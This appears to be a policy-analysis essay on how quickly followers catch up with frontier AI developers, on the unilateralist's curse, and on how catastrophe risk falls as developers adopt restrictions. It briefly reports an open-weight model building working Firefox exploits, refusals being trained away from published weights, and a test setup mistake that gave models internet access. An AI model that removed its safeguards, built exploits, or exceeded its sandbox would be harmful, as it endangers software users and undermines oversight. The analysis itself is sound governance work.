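Better chips make a given amount of computation cheaper, as OpenAI's electricity use shows. Its computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, roughly a ninefold increase. Its compute grew about 17-fold over the same period, so compute per watt nearly doubled. Far more chips are also available. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI compute added each quarter has been doubling every nine months.

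Algorithms improve as well. Better network designs, data and training methods can produce the same result with less computation. DeepSeek trained both its R1 update of May 2025 and its V3.2 model of December 2025 with a little over 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, by Epoch AI's estimates, but the first scored about 142 and the second about 146. Ideas like these spread through papers, published models and employees who change jobs, and they are hard to contain because researchers can remember them.

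A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. However, the follower still needs a decent model to start from, and copying a model's answers is a poor way to overtake it. The leader can block accounts that seem to be collecting answers in bulk, but it can't do this perfectly while selling access to the public. Outsiders usually can't tell how much of a follower's progress came from distillation.

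Published weights remove the need to train a model. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epoch researchers gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 a series of Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The researchers ran the test offline, and they couldn't get the same result against Google's Chrome. Z.ai paid to train GLM 5.3, but anyone who can rent a suitable server can use it.

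None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full information about training data that an open-source definition requires. Someone who downloads such a model can run it and modify it, including by training away its refusals, but would have trouble building its successor. The modified copy may still be enough for the argument about holdouts. If a published model is already dangerous, anyone with enough hardware could deploy it without restrictions, rather than only about ten actors.

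Stolen weights have almost the same effect as openly released ones, except that the thief may keep them secret. Training a frontier model takes a huge cluster of chips, but the weights are files, and a thief who copies them catches up with that model in a day. Theft also defeats deployment restrictions more thoroughly than capability restrictions, because a thief can steal a powerful model that its developer keeps locked away, but not one that the developer never trained.

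### A moving frontier and a fixed level

Only three companies are at the front, even though computation keeps getting cheaper and ideas keep spreading, because the leaders' spending grows too. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

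Most of that money does not go into one training run. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between serving customers and research, and in 2024 Epoch AI found that most of the research share went to experiments instead of final training runs. Developers rarely publish what a single run costs, but Anthropic's chief executive put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, at a few tens of millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI. A current flagship surely costs more, and the leader also has to pay for failed experiments, many of which a follower can skip once it knows what worked.

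The cost of staying at the frontier has therefore been rising, while the cost of reaching any particular past level has been falling. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10<sup>26</sup>. If the threshold instead moves to include only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, the median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

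Epoch AI's own projection is similar. The first model it estimated to have been trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025. If the trends at the time of the projection continued, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. One developer may account for several of these models, so the number of developers grows more slowly.

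The argument for near-universal adoption depends on a fixed threshold of dangerous capability. A system that could cause a catastrophe in 2027 does not become harmless in 2029 because better systems exist by then. Better defenses might make it less dangerous, as the toy calculation about software flaws suggested, but they develop separately and may not keep up. An agreement among frontier developers could include everyone able to build such a system on the day they sign it, and two years later miss several developers who have since become able to build one.

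### How long catching up takes

Catch-up time is how long a developer with fewer resources needs to reach the level at which the leaders stopped. A simple formula gives a first estimate. Suppose the leader trains a system and then stops, and a follower has 1/*k* as much compute. Suppose also that better algorithms halve the computation needed for the same result every *h* months. The follower has to wait until the requirement has fallen by a factor of *k*, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(*k*) halvings, so

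catch-up time = *h* × log<sub>2</sub>(*k*)

Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 3.3 halvings to match the leader's current performance, and one with a hundredth needs about 6.6.

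| Computation needed halves every | Follower with a tenth of the compute | Follower with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |

A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute waits only twice as long to match a given frontier system as a developer with a tenth, because the compute needed to build that system halves at regular intervals. A lead in chips therefore delays competitors less than its size suggests.

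Recent followers have caught up much faster than the formula predicts. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025 and DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025 both score about 142. DeepSeek used roughly an eighth of the computation, for which the formula predicts a lag of 24 months, but the actual lag was three months. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the computation, less than six months after GPT-5's release. The formula predicts 28 months. Taken literally, the Kimi case implies that the computation needed to reach a given score was halving every 1.6 months.

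The 1.6-month figure is too unreliable to use in the formula. Epoch labels its computation figure for GPT-5 speculative, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Moonshot may also have gained from distillation or from training toward public tests, neither of which is the kind of algorithmic improvement Ho and colleagues measured. The leaders may not have used their computation very efficiently, either. Still, the comparison suggests that 27 months is too long an estimate for a follower who can study a rival's published work and buy access to its models.

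The formula also assumes that the follower never gets more chips. If its compute doubles every *d* months, the rates of the two kinds of progress add, and the catch-up time becomes log<sub>2</sub>(*k*) / (1/*h* + 1/*d*). If *h* is 8 months, a follower that starts with a tenth of the compute and doubles it every year needs 16 months instead of 27.

The same expression applies to a race in which nobody stops. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute every year, so *d* is 6 months. A rival that always had a tenth of OpenAI's compute would never reach the frontier, but it would reach every capability level OpenAI had reached, including dangerous ones, about 11 months later.

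Leaders who stop for safety would presumably stop before the dangerous level, so followers would take longer to reach that level than the formula suggests. If a dangerous system takes ten times the compute of the system the leaders stopped at, a follower with a tenth of the leaders' compute has effectively a hundredth of what it needs, and the basic estimate rises from 27 months to 53. The follower would also have to make the second tenfold increase without a stronger model to copy, and none of the measured lags show how fast followers progress on their own.

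A pause could slow the followers further. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow if fewer people work on AI capabilities and less compute is available for experiments. If the halving time doubled to 16 months, a follower with a tenth of the compute would need about 53 months. AI systems that doubled the pace of algorithmic progress would instead cut the halving time to 4 months and the wait to 13. A holdout might have such systems too, particularly if the leaders had published or sold them before stopping.

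Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries controlling compute could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody would build a world-ending system. He doubts that a pause could last for decades, mainly because algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than chips. A treaty could tighten its compute limits over time to allow for this, as a later section discusses. His guess assumes strong controls on chips, whereas the lags of 2026 arose under weaker ones.

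### What keeps the number small

Money is one barrier, but many governments and a fair number of companies could raise tens of billions of dollars if they thought it was important enough. Chips are harder to get. Only a few firms can make the most advanced ones or the machines that produce them, and the United States restricts exports of both to China.

Those controls have had a large effect on hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. That shortage should ease by 2028, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's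 chips to be pulling further ahead in performance by then. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply that year, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Satellite images provide similar evidence. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site cost $6.4 billion and holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, which is less than OpenAI was using at the end of 2023.

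A lag of three or four months is surprisingly short given that gap in hardware. It is partly explained by Chinese developers renting computing power in other countries, which the export controls did not prevent. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report based on the *South China Morning Post*, puts this remote access at the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips in 2026, about twelve times the capacity of the Horinger site. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million.

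Losing this access would probably slow China's developers but not stop them from building frontier systems. Suppose one of them releases a model two months behind the leaders, then can't produce a successor for a year. It would end that year 14 months behind if the leaders kept advancing. If the leaders stopped, it would still catch up, but later than it otherwise would have.

Governments can also loosen export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping them, calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Chip controls also do little to stop Chinese developers from reading published papers or hiring researchers. And once someone publishes a model's weights, others can run it with far fewer chips than it took to train.

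## Why the least cautious developer decides

With about ten capable developers, dangerous systems stay out of use only if all ten decide not to deploy one. Even if every developer were honest and wanted only what was best for the world, one of them could still deploy a dangerous system. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

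Geoengineering is one example. Suppose any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen study the idea and decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs, so it goes ahead and everyone's climate changes. The twenty estimates may be accurate on average, but the most favorable one determines whether the particles are released.

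Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. But an overoptimistic bidder bears the loss himself, whereas a mistaken deployment can harm everyone.

### The model and a worked example

Bostrom and colleagues imagine *N* actors who all want to take an action only if it is good for the world. The action has a true value *V*, which none of them knows. Each actor's estimate equals *V* plus a random error, independent of the others' errors, and each actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. If the action is harmful, so that *V* is negative, the probability that a given actor takes it anyway is

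*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

and the probability that at least one of them does is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

Suppose each developer independently estimates the value of deploying a powerful AI system, with errors that follow a bell curve. Suppose also that deployment is harmful by one standard deviation of those errors, which is roughly the size of a typical mistake. A developer then deploys only if it overestimates the value by more than that, which happens 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one developer deploys is 58 percent with five developers and 82 percent with ten.

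| True harm, in standard deviations of the error | One developer | Five developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| 2 | 2% | 11% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

None of these developers is biased or selfish. Their estimates average −1, the true value, but the most optimistic of ten estimates averages about +0.5.

The unilateralist's curse is much weaker when the harm is large compared with the uncertainty about it. Ten developers would almost never deploy a system whose danger was obvious to all of them. The curse matters most when a system is seriously dangerous but developers can still disagree about whether it is, and the evidence about the models of 2026 leaves plenty of room for that.

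Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever performs it, which fits AI rather badly. A developer may believe, perhaps correctly, that deployment by a rival would be harmful but that its own would be beneficial, because it trusts its own safeguards more. In that case the developers are estimating different things, so a rival's refusal to deploy is weaker evidence that deployment is a mistake.

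### When developers share evidence

The developers' errors are also unlikely to be independent. They read the same papers, hire from one another and use many of the same tests. A simple way to represent this is to split each developer's error into a shared part *S* and a private part *E*:

error = √*ρ* × *S* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *E*

Both parts follow the same bell curve as before, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two developers' errors. In the example, each developer still has a 16 percent chance of wrongly deploying the system, but a higher correlation lowers the chance that at least one of them does.

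| Correlation between errors | At least one of five deploys | At least one of ten deploys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 30% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

At a correlation of 0.9, ten developers pose less than twice the risk of one, so arguments that multiply the risk by the number of developers overstate it.

But shared evidence here makes the developers more likely to be wrong at the same time, without making any of them more accurate. If a widely used safety test has a flaw, it could mislead all ten developers, leaving no cautious majority to object.

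### Reasons that are not mistakes

Real developers also differ in what they want. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper that preceded the 2016 article, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note that a self-interested actor can go wrong because its interests conflict with the common good or because it overestimates how much it stands to gain.

In the model, a developer adds any private benefit to its estimate before deciding. Suppose one of the five developers expects profits that it values at one standard deviation. Its chance of deploying rises from 16 to 50 percent, and the chance that at least one of the five deploys rises from 58 to 75 percent. Better evidence would reduce the errors but not the profits, so a developer that knows exactly how harmful its system is will still deploy it if the private benefit is larger than the harm it takes into account.

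Carlsmith expects some developers to tolerate more risk than others, and this tolerance has much the same effect. So does a government's fear of falling behind a rival country, or disbelief in the danger.

The leaders of AI companies have disagreed publicly about how dangerous AI is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an Axios conference in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". On Joe Rogan's podcast that February, Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, had put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he had no precise number, but that the risk was not zero and probably not negligible. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes chips and also trains large models, complained on another podcast that respected people had done damage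 with end-of-the-world stories.

AI researchers also disagree about the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. The rest, roughly half or more, thought the chance was lower.

These figures do not show which developer is least cautious. Amodei and Musk gave two of the highest estimates, and both run companies at or near the frontier. A developer can also believe that AI is very dangerous in the long run but that its own current systems are fairly safe, as Anthropic did in its August risk report. The model depends on judgments about particular deployments, and developers publish far less about those than about long-term risk.

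Fear can even encourage deployment. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an actor that considers its own system safer than a rival's has more reason to deploy early the worse it expects a catastrophe to be. The paper presents this as a version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different. The actor in Bostrom's model goes ahead because it underestimates the harm, whereas this one goes ahead because it fears what somebody else will do. (A later section covers how rivals respond to each other.)

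### What people do in experiments

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) provides direct experimental evidence for the curse. It reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. Some experiments used written scenarios, and others were games for money. The people who could each force an event to happen shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it. People usually acted alone too often.

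They also did not want to be solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes stopped them from doing something that looked worthwhile. This reluctance reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. That is mildly encouraging because frontier AI has few developers and high stakes. However, large companies spread responsibility over many people, which may weaken the reluctance.

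One of the games involved two boxes, A and B, with a prize in one of them. The group opened A unless at least one member insisted on B. Each member received a private hint with a stated chance of being correct. *Unilateralist*, Baldava's simulation of this game, gives approximate figures for how reliable a hint people required before insisting on B. In groups of three, they required about 76 percent, close to the best threshold of about 75. In a group of forty, the best threshold is about 96 percent, but people would still insist on B at about 77. Raising the prize from one cent to one dollar raised the threshold people used by about four points. People seem to have responded more to the stakes than to the number of others who could act.

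Piezunka and Schilke, in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, found a larger adjustment. They asked 140 business students, working in small teams, to vote on investing in nine young companies, five of which had actually failed. Students voted for 2.9 companies on average when a single yes committed the whole team, and 3.9 when it took two. Across 50 teams from this study and a similar one, the number of investments teams made did not differ significantly between the two rules, so the students' caution may have offset much of the effect of the looser rule.

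That caution disappeared when participants believed they had information their teammates lacked. The voting rule then no longer had a detectable effect on their votes. Every AI developer knows things about its own system that outsiders don't, so it may be especially likely to trust its own judgment when the others hold back.

### Which remedies could work among rivals

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone should reduce their willingness to do so by enough to cancel the group's bias toward action. They describe several ways to follow it.

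The actors can pool their information. If the five developers in the example averaged their independent estimates and acted on the result, the chance of a mistaken deployment would fall from 58 percent to about 1 percent. Rival companies could exchange some information, such as test results and incident reports, without handing over their models. But a company may not want to publish evidence that its product is dangerous, and a detailed account of a dangerous technique can teach it to others. Even well-informed people often still disagree after sharing everything they know.

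Each actor can instead demand a larger expected benefit before going ahead. Under the paper's assumptions, the best threshold for a group of four is an estimated benefit of one standard deviation rather than zero. In the worked example, this cuts the chance that at least one of four developers deploys from 50 percent to 9 percent. If deployment were beneficial by one standard deviation instead of harmful, at least one of them would still go ahead 94 percent of the time.

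*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that fully rational actors would make such an allowance without any agreement. A developer's choice matters only if nobody else deploys, and if nobody else does, the others have probably seen bad signs. The developer should therefore hesitate even when its own evidence looks good. But if everybody always hesitated, their inaction would carry no information, so each should act on good signs only some of the time. With fifteen actors whose evidence is right 75 percent of the time, and with good and bad outcomes equally likely and equally important, each should act on a good sign about 15 percent of the time. By the essay's formulas, when the action is harmful, somebody would then take it 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if everyone simply trusted their own evidence and 2 percent if they decided by majority vote.

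Developers can therefore greatly reduce the risk if they can arrange to defer to the group. In the five-developer example, a binding majority vote allows the harmful deployment 3 percent of the time. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, lowers the risk to 16 percent, the same as with a single developer.

Bostrom and colleagues cite a precedent from 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for continuing. But those scientists were deciding about experiments in their own field, and had far less money at stake than AI companies do now.

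AI companies would also have to agree on who gets a vote. If only capable developers vote, a company that stopped building frontier systems because it thought them too dangerous would eventually lose its vote, leaving the decision to those who had disagreed. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem, along with that of a participant that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Deferring to national law helps within a country, but the most permissive country can then end up deciding.

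A developer could decide to deploy a system only if it thinks most other developers would vote to allow it. It could adopt this rule immediately, without sharing secrets or negotiating with anyone. But companies that have spent billions of dollars on AI are likely to favor deploying it more than the public does. The rule might therefore stop a developer that is much less cautious than the rest and still permit something most people would reject.

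Pooling evidence looks like the most practical of these remedies, because companies can share some of it while still competing. But it doesn't stop a developer that understands the danger and deploys anyway. The other remedies also depend on good will, unless someone can enforce the result.

Deference also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites people who did great good by acting against prevailing opinion, such as Harriet Tubman and the medical reformer Ignaz Semmelweis. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if everyone had conformed. They suggest that people may remember the successes of independent action more easily than its failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have made some extra independence useful.

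In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) notes that a chemist who is too hopeful about a new drug does little harm, because later trials will probably expose the problem, and that society often relies on people trying ideas most of their peers consider worthless. He argues that the curse matters more for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, which lack such checks, and he thought future AI would belong to all three categories. AI has more rules now than it did in 2016, but a later check is of little use if the first serious failure is irreversible.

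### When one developer can block

The same mathematics applies when any one actor can block an action by refusing to take part. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the others consider beneficial. A good proposal fails if the most pessimistic member misjudges it.

A safety agreement that needs every capable developer can fail because one of them misjudges it. If ten developers independently judge an agreement whose benefit equals one standard deviation of their errors, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is 82 percent. This is the same as the chance that at least one of ten wrongly deploys an equally harmful system. Ten well-meaning developers could therefore fail to reach the agreement and end up with the dangerous deployment it was meant to prevent.

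People may be less willing to block something when they know their refusal will be decisive. In another of Piezunka and Schilke's experiments, participants approved an average of 5.3 of the nine companies when a single no could stop an investment, and 4.7 when it took three. Developers might similarly hesitate to be the one that ruins an agreement.

Negotiators can also require fewer signatures. In the example, an agreement that needs nine of the ten developers fails 49 percent of the time, and one that needs eight fails 20 percent of the time. A lower threshold makes an agreement much easier to start, but it can leave one or two holdouts free to deploy.

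## How total risk falls as more developers adopt restrictions

If half of the capable developers restrict their systems, the risk of catastrophe might fall by half or barely change. This depends mainly on how dangerous each remaining developer is and whether their systems would fail for separate reasons or the same one.

### The basic formula

Suppose *k* developers deploy dangerous systems without restrictions. Each has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, and restricted developers cause none. The world escapes only if all *k* developers avoid a catastrophe, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so

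total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

The formula for the unilateralist's curse has the same form, but there *p* was the chance that a developer deploys a harmful system. Here it is the chance that a developer's unrestricted deployment ends in catastrophe. With ten capable developers, the formula gives these totals:

| Developers without restrictions | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
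| 10 | 9.6% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 8.6% | 61% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 41% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 19% | 75% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |

If each unrestricted developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, total risk falls almost in proportion to adoption. Two developers are very unlikely to both cause one, so the total risk is close to the sum of the individual risks, and restricting half of the developers removes about half of it.

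If each of ten unrestricted developers has an independent 50 percent chance of causing a disaster, the first five to adopt restrictions together lower the total risk by only 3 percentage points, while the last one lowers it by 50. The first adopter makes little difference because the other nine developers would probably cause a disaster anyway. If each developer's chance is *p* and *k* developers are still unrestricted, the next adoption lowers the total risk by *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>. When *p* is 10 percent, this is 3.9 points for the first of the ten and 10 points for the last.

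Early adoption still matters when each unrestricted developer has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, because each adopter doubles the chance of avoiding one. But the first five of ten developers to adopt restrictions only raise that chance from 0.1 percent to 3.1 percent. Most of the benefit comes if the other developers follow. The last holdout can lower the risk by 50 percentage points only because the other nine have already restricted their systems.

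People who disagree about whether one deployment is enough for a catastrophe therefore disagree about which column applies. Yudkowsky's *p* is close to 100 percent, so on his view early adopters make almost no difference. A reader who finds Christiano's reply convincing might choose a column with a lower *p*, where every adopter helps.

The value of *p* also depends on the period it covers. If each unrestricted developer has a constant 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the total risk over fifty years is 99 percent with ten such developers, 92 percent with five and 39 percent with one. Total risk that falls in proportion to the number of unrestricted developers over one year can follow the pattern in the right-hand column over several decades.

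Restrictions may also fail. If they cut each developer's risk from 50 percent to 5 percent instead of to zero, the total risk is 68 percent with one holdout and still 40 percent when all ten developers adopt them.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing laboratories in more detail, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates. With all three racing, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one laboratory cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the chance falls to 57 percent, and if all three do, it falls to 6 percent. One laboratory therefore achieves 27 percent of the reduction that all three would achieve together, a little less than its proportional share. The basic formula gives a similar result. Three equal developers with a combined risk of 75 percent each have a *p* of 37 percent, and removing one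 lowers the total to 60 percent. Gan's figure is slightly lower because the other two laboratories slow down somewhat in response.

### Failures that share one cause

Capable developers build their systems in similar ways, so the systems' failures may not be independent. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, reports the concern that AI agents that share some components could also share weaknesses. It found only six papers in the two fields on the collective safety of many AI systems.

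In the extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that the standard training method has a fatal flaw. If it does, every unrestricted system built with it causes a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, none do. The total risk is 10 percent whether one developer or ten go without restrictions, and it falls to zero only when every developer adopts them. The next table compares this case with independent failures and with a mixture in which a shared flaw accounts for about half of each developer's 10 percent risk.

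| Developers without restrictions | Independent failures | About half shared | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If unrestricted developers' failures all share one cause, the total risk from many such developers is lower than the basic formula suggests, but partial adoption doesn't reduce it. If only some failures share a cause, partial adoption still reduces risk, though less than if all failures were independent.

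Which column applies depends on the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a basic flaw in present training methods, which would be a shared cause affecting every developer that uses them. A careless mistake in one company's test setup, like the one that gave Anthropic's models internet access, is much closer to an independent failure. If the main worry is that nobody knows how to align a very capable system, the shared-cause column probably fits better.

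### Developers of unequal size

The basic formula treats all ten developers as equally dangerous. If they differ, total risk is one minus the product of the unrestricted developers' chances of avoiding a catastrophe. For example, if the leader has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and nine smaller developers have a 2 percent chance each, the total risk is 42 percent. It falls to 17 percent if only the leader adopts restrictions, but only to 30 percent if all nine others adopt them and the leader refuses.

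*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies two rival countries, one six months ahead of the other. Its numbers are also illustrative. When both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent, with 67 points coming from the leader's systems and 13 from the follower's. If the leader pauses for twelve months and uses the time for safety research, the total falls to 29 percent, even though the follower restricts nothing.

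This result depends heavily on what happens after one country wins. Gan's main version counts danger only until one side has AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, on the assumption that the winner can then end the risk from the other side. If the follower's program stays dangerous until it reaches the same point, the leader's pause lowers total risk only from 99 percent to 94 percent. The leader's adoption therefore matters much more if a safe leader can protect everyone else.

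Total risk can even rise when the leader adopts restrictions. In Gan's model, capping the leader's monthly risk lowers its own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, ignoring the follower. But the cap slows the leader most in the late stages, when systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same high level of capability. The combined risk rises from 80 to 97 percent. A rule that spreads the delay over the whole period and sets aside more computing power for safety research cuts the combined risk to 41 percent.

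### When adoption makes the holdouts more dangerous

Adoption can also change *p* for the developers that remain. Some customers of a restricted system will want what it no longer offers, and may move to one that still does. (A later section looks at how far users have actually moved.)

In a simple model, ten developers each have a tenth of all use, and each developer's risk grows with its use. If each poses a 1 percent risk when unrestricted, the total risk is 9.6 percent. If five adopt restrictions and half of their users move to the other five, those five have 75 percent of all use, and the total risk falls to 7.3 percent. It would fall to 4.9 percent if no users moved. If nine adopt restrictions and half of their users move to the remaining developer, the total risk is 5.4 percent, compared with 1 percent if no users move.

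When a developer restricts its system, someone who wants to write computer viruses has a much stronger reason to switch to a competitor than someone who wants help with a letter. Nearly all the misuse may therefore move to less restricted systems even if most customers stay. Where customers go matters less if the danger comes from a system inside a developer's own laboratory, although their money may pay for a more powerful system.

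The weaker defenses of restricted developers can also raise a lone holdout's *p*. Suppose *p* is 10 percent when ten strong developers can check one another, but 30 percent for a single holdout surrounded by restricted systems. If nine of the ten adopt restrictions, total risk then falls from 65 percent to 30 percent, whereas it would have fallen to 10 percent if the holdout's *p* had not changed. If the holdout's *p* had risen to 65 percent, total risk would not have fallen at all.

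### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The economics paper *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) gives a general way to describe these differences. It distinguishes cases in which the benefit to everyone depends on the sum of individual efforts, the smallest effort (weakest link) or the largest effort (best shot).

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses the defense of a city to illustrate three ways individual efforts can determine overall security. The strength of a single wall may depend on the combined work of its builders. If the wall's height varies, attackers will climb over at the lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest one may matter.

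If nine developers each put 10 units of effort into safety and the tenth puts in 1, the sum is 91, the minimum is 1 and the maximum is 10. If the tenth developer then raises its effort to 10, the sum rises by about a tenth, the minimum rises tenfold and the maximum doesn't change.

Let *p* be the probability that an unrestricted developer causes an accident. When *p* is small and failures are independent, the risks add up, so each developer that adopts restrictions lowers the total. When *p* is large, or failures share one cause, total risk depends almost entirely on whether any developer remains unrestricted. The claim that restriction needs near-universal adoption therefore assumes that *p* is large or that failures share a cause.

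Misuse is usually closer to a weakest-link problem, because attackers can choose which system to use. If nine developers refuse to help with a biological weapon but a tenth has published a model that will help just as well, the nine refusals offer little protection. They still help somewhat, because some attackers won't know about the tenth model or be able to run it, and being refused may delay or expose attackers. But extra caution by the nine won't stop an attacker who has already found the tenth model.

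Defensive research is mostly a best-shot problem. One good vaccine design can protect people everywhere, and one laboratory that works out how to align strong systems can publish the method. A single very capable and careful developer can therefore do more good than nine mediocre ones. A holdout can't undo the discovery, but it can decline to use it. Similarly, a software fix protects a hospital's patients only after the hospital installs it, so using a discovery can be a weakest-link problem even when the research was not.

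These categories also affect how much effort people make. Hirshleifer found that voluntary effort falls short of the ideal much less in weakest-link cases than in sums, because nobody can leave the work to others when the smallest contribution determines the result. The shortfall is larger than in sums in best-shot cases, where only the best contribution counts and everyone can wait for somebody else to make it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, reports experiments that strongly confirmed this pattern.

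That result is encouraging for restriction, but it assumes that the participants have similar incentives. In Varian's model, the reliability of a weakest-link system depends on the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs. Everyone else will match that participant's effort, because anything above it is wasted. If new participants differ in their costs, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, since the least willing of thirty is likely to be less willing than the least willing of ten. When efforts add up instead, adding participants makes the system more reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with low costs.

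Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem that the world solved. Every country had to immunize enough people that the virus could not keep spreading there. If one had fallen short, the virus could have survived there and returned to the others. The World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, after two years of surveillance and searching, according to a case history from the Center for Global Development.

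Eradicating smallpox was harder than the theory predicted. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, notes that in theory no country should have been tempted to leave the work to others. But some countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease, so success depended on outside help. Raising the money was difficult even though the worldwide benefits were more than 400 times the costs. Barrett concludes that success was not inevitable.

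Restricting AI is harder than eradicating smallpox in at least two ways. The countries that delayed eradication lacked capacity, which others could supply. An AI holdout has plenty of capacity and may not want to restrict its systems, so others would have to pay or persuade it to give up capabilities. Eradication also had an end point, after which countries could stop routine vaccination. Restriction has no such end point as long as cheaper computation and better methods keep producing new capable developers.

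### The time that partial adoption buys

Suppose any unrestricted system above a certain capability level will cause a catastrophe, and one developer will never agree to restrictions. Partial adoption can't prevent the catastrophe by itself, but it can delay it, because the holdout may reach that level later than the leading developers would have.

The length of the delay depends on the fastest holdout. If the seven trailing developers restrict their systems and the three leaders don't, there is no delay. If only the leader stops, the delay lasts until the runner-up catches up. In Epoch AI's recent scores, third place was about eight months of progress behind first, so if Anthropic and OpenAI had halted, Google would have taken roughly eight months to reach Anthropic's level. Adoption therefore delays progress most when it starts with the leaders, even in cases where total risk hardly falls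 until the last holdout joins.

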